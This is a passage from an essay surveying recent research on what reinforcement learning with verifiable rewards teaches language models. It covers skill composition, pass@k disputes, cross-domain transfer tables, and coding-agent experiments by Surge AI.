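A second reply is that RLVR can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual operations on strings of letters. For example, if one operation reverses a word and another doubles each letter, applying both to "cat" gives "ttaacc". They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on combinations of these operations. The model learned to handle combinations it hadn't practised, including longer ones, and the skill carried over to a different task as long as the model knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

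In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on the individual operations alone didn't teach the model to combine them. This may explain why Sun and colleagues' model seldom managed to combine two mathematical skills after training on each separately. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems that chain questions together, so that each answer is needed for the next question. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on chains of two questions scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% for one trained on the original single questions.

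A model may learn to combine skills in some arrangements but not in others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve games with more numbers and find solutions whose structure they hadn't met in training. But they remained weak on some structures, even when the number of steps was the same.

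In an experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, a small model developed a new method during training. They first trained it from scratch to simplify strings of symbols by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol, and made many of the problems too long to solve one rule at a time within the output limit. The model began to combine rules into valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused them on other problems. Before the rewarded training, it had solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at that level with 16 attempts.

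A larger model, Qwen3-4B, did something similar with logic circuits. The researchers first taught it to remove one component at a time, then rewarded it for correct final answers. It learned shortcuts that removed several components at once. One shortcut simplified "X, or else exactly one of Y and Y" to X, since "exactly one of Y and Y" is never true. Neither stage of training had demonstrated or required this shortcut, but the model applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits.

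The hard problems in these experiments were hard largely because the usual solution was too long for the output limit. The base models might have solved many of them with a higher limit. Still, finding a valid shortcut that nobody demonstrated goes beyond learning to apply a known solution reliably.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a limit to this. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model two kinds of arithmetic problem. In one, it had to apply a series of steps to a known number, which suits working forwards. In the other, it had to find the unknown starting number, which suits working backwards. Models that had learned only one approach levelled off at about 60% or 50% accuracy during reinforcement learning. A model that had learned both, and at first chose between them at random, passed 95%. Reinforcement learning taught it which approach to use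 for each problem, but no model that started with only one approach invented the other.

These results are compatible. Reinforcement learning can combine steps a model already takes into new methods and teach it when to use them, but it has trouble if the model lacks a necessary step. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that the results depended on earlier training. Their small model developed shortcuts reliably only if its pre-training had included several simplifications in a row, and the same number scattered among other steps wasn't enough.

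### The dispute in late 2026

Researchers still disagree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that RLVR lets the model solve "essentially no problems" it couldn't already solve. On a 30-question test, failing one more question would lower pass@64 by that much, so this result adds little to the earlier evidence.

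*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the opposite result. Training a 1-billion-parameter model raised its pass@1 on school mathematics from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta emphasise that the model could already solve nearly all the problems before training. But this meant pass@256 could rise by at most 5.5 percentage points, and it rose by almost half of that.

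Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Bangera and Gupta found that the model's internal activity distinguished correct steps from mistaken ones about equally well throughout training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end. The studies looked for different things in different models, so both could be right.

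The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less clear as tasks get longer, because small errors add up, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. A base model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of completing the task even once in 256 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will complete the task 37% of the time. Pass@256 would show a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already take.

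For this reason, RLVR may let models solve unfamiliar problems that were practically out of reach before, even if it only makes them more reliable. It is not known whether this explains the proofs of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't compare them before and after RLVR.

### From one school subject to another

The dispute so far is about what RLVR does to the skill it trains. Part (b) depends on what it does to other skills. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four fields, and tested every copy in all four. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained.

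| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Qwen improved at mathematics whatever field it was trained on, but it improved a lot at logic and puzzles only when it was trained on them directly. Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training included a great deal of mathematics, so practice in almost any field could bring out skills it already had. If so, the gains in mathematics come partly from recovering old skills.

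Some of what looks like transfer may simply be the model learning to complete and format its answers. The model began at about 40% on the mathematics test, MATH500, but *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same base model at 71.6%. On the science test, GPQA, it began at about 10%, although random guessing among the four options would score 25%. The copy trained on mathematics finished at 19.6%, still worse than guessing. The model was probably failing to finish its answers or to write them in the form that the marking program expected.

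Training a model in one field can also lower its scores in another. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 25.4% in science, compared with 38.3% for one trained only on science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 40.8% in science.

Yin and colleagues used the same base model to test whether gains spread to work without a single right answer. One copy practised 5,000 mathematics problems, which a program marked. Another practised 5,000 open-ended chat requests, which a reward model scored. (A reward model is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.)

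| Test | Before | After mathematics | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics raised the score on short programs by 24 points, but training on chat raised it by almost as much, so the improvement can't have much to do with mathematics. Both kinds of training may have taught the base model something more general, such as responding to a request with a complete answer. Format alone doesn't explain the gains in mathematics, because Yin and colleagues checked the errors on MATH500 and found that only 1.8% of the base model's answers were correct but badly formatted. They report no similar check for code.

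Scores on the open-ended tests depended much more on the training. The model trained on mathematics improved but stayed far behind the one trained on chat. Yin and colleagues then scored the mathematics answers with the reward model instead of the marking program, but this made little difference. To do well on open-ended requests, the model needed both a reward for quality and practice at requests where quality could vary. However, another model judged the open-ended tests, so the scores reflect its preferences, which may differ from people's.

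How a model learns a subject also affects what carries over. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) separately tested skills such as calculating, listing cases and finding errors. Models that learned mathematics by imitating written solutions often became better at one or two skills and worse at others, while models that learned it by reinforcement learning kept a more even balance. Training by either method carried over poorly to tasks that don't require reasoning.

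### Does mathematics help code more than code helps mathematics?

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models to choose the correct solution from several candidates, one using mathematics problems and the other using code. They conclude that training on mathematics also improved the selection of code, whereas training on code gave only limited improvements in mathematics.

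Whether mathematics practice helps with code more than code practice helps with mathematics depends on how we count. When the candidates came from a model of the same size, mathematics practice raised the score on code by 1.7 points and code practice raised it by 2.1, so mathematics was about four fifths as useful as practising code itself. On three mathematics competitions, code practice raised the average score by 4.7 points and mathematics practice raised it by 13.9, so code was only about a third as useful as practising mathematics. Code practice still added more points in mathematics than mathematics practice added in code, because scores in mathematics were easier to raise.

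The researchers also point out that tests catch only some of the mistakes in a program, so code was marked less accurately than mathematics. The model may have learned less from code for that reason, and better tests might shrink the difference between the two directions.

### From one coding job to another

In the largest of these experiments, which tested agents, Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. They scored each attempt with hidden tests. In the 1,000 tasks that involved changing an existing codebase, an attempt scored zero if it broke anything that had worked before. After training, the model did better on all six outside benchmarks that the researchers tried.

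| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The most striking gain is on SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems that can take hours, a scale beyond anything in the training. But the rise from 5% to 25% means five tasks solved instead of one, which could be luck. The smaller gain on SWE-Bench Pro isn't statistically significant by itself either. Taken together, the gains are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and so are the gains on the benchmarks released after the researchers had collected their training tasks (p = 0.004).

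All six benchmarks involve programming or command-line work, so this is transfer from one coding job to another. The model learned more than the details of its training tasks, but these results don't show that it became better at design or law. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and so has an interest in showing that they are useful.

The same company tested whether training on office work improves coding. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5, a 122-billion-parameter model, on 363 tasks involving tools and materials such as spreadsheets, calendars and web pages. None was a software engineering task, but the model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

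This doesn't prove that practice at office work caused the gains. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model that may have passed on habits from its own training on code. The researchers say they can't separate the effects of the two stages. They also trained only one model, so they don't know how much the gains would vary if they repeated the experiment.

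### Habits, knowledge and judgement

Both teams at Surge AI compared what the agents did before and after training and noticed better planning and checking afterward. In one coding task, the original Kimi model built nearly everything in a list of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, so 16 of 137 tests failed. After training, it put them where the instructions said and passed all the tests. Near misses like this were common. The base model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature.

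Another task was to write a program that solves a physics equation, with no reference answer to test it against. The original model assumed that the problem had one dimension instead of two, then tested its program on data that relied on the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it and checked whether its program recovered it. The check exposed an error that the model could then fix. The training set contained no tasks like this, but every task in it had required the model to find its own evidence that its work was right.

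These examples come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they will make the training look good. The office experiment is a fairer comparison because it covers all 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112.

The trained models were persistent in following each task through to the last requirement, but they did not work for longer. On DeepSWE, the median number of steps fell from 150 to 98.

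Domain knowledge seems to carry over much less. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, mathematics practice did not change the science score. Mehta and colleagues think Kimi already had most of the knowledge the new tasks required, so better habits were enough to finish them. Good habits don't replace a necessary skill that a model lacks, just as written advice barely helped the weaker agents in Brainfuck until they also had working code.

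Judgement about work that has no clear marking rule doesn't carry over well either. A model can learn from code to check every requirement in a specification, but an architect's client may not know their requirements until they see a drawing. This would help explain part (b). A model trained mostly on code would bring careful working habits to other jobs, but would still need separate practice to recognise a good design or research question.

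### What these experiments can't separate

The experiments that compare school subjects used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the scores in both tables come from a model with 4 billion. Models this small have more basic habits left to learn than Claude or GPT, so their gains may be unusually large. But larger models contain more knowledge, which could give reinforcement learning more to combine. We therefore can't tell whether transfer is larger or smaller in the leading models than in these.

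Pre-training also makes the cause of a gain hard to identify. Nearly all these experiments used Qwen models, whose training data already included mathematics and code. When practice at logic improves such a model's mathematics, the model may have learned something from logic that applies to mathematics, or the practice may have brought out mathematics it had already learned. Chen and colleagues mention findings that models can improve even when the training signal is very small or inaccurate, which supports the second explanation. Researchers could test this by training another copy of the model on the same problems, with its answers marked right or wrong at random. Any improvement in that copy would not be due to solving the problems correctly, so researchers could subtract it from the apparent transfer.

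None of these experiments trained an agent only on code and then tested it on design, sales or legal work, which would be the most direct test for part (b). Surge AI has tested two models on code, one trained on its coding tasks and the other on its office tasks. A good first step would be to test the model trained on coding tasks on the office tasks as well.
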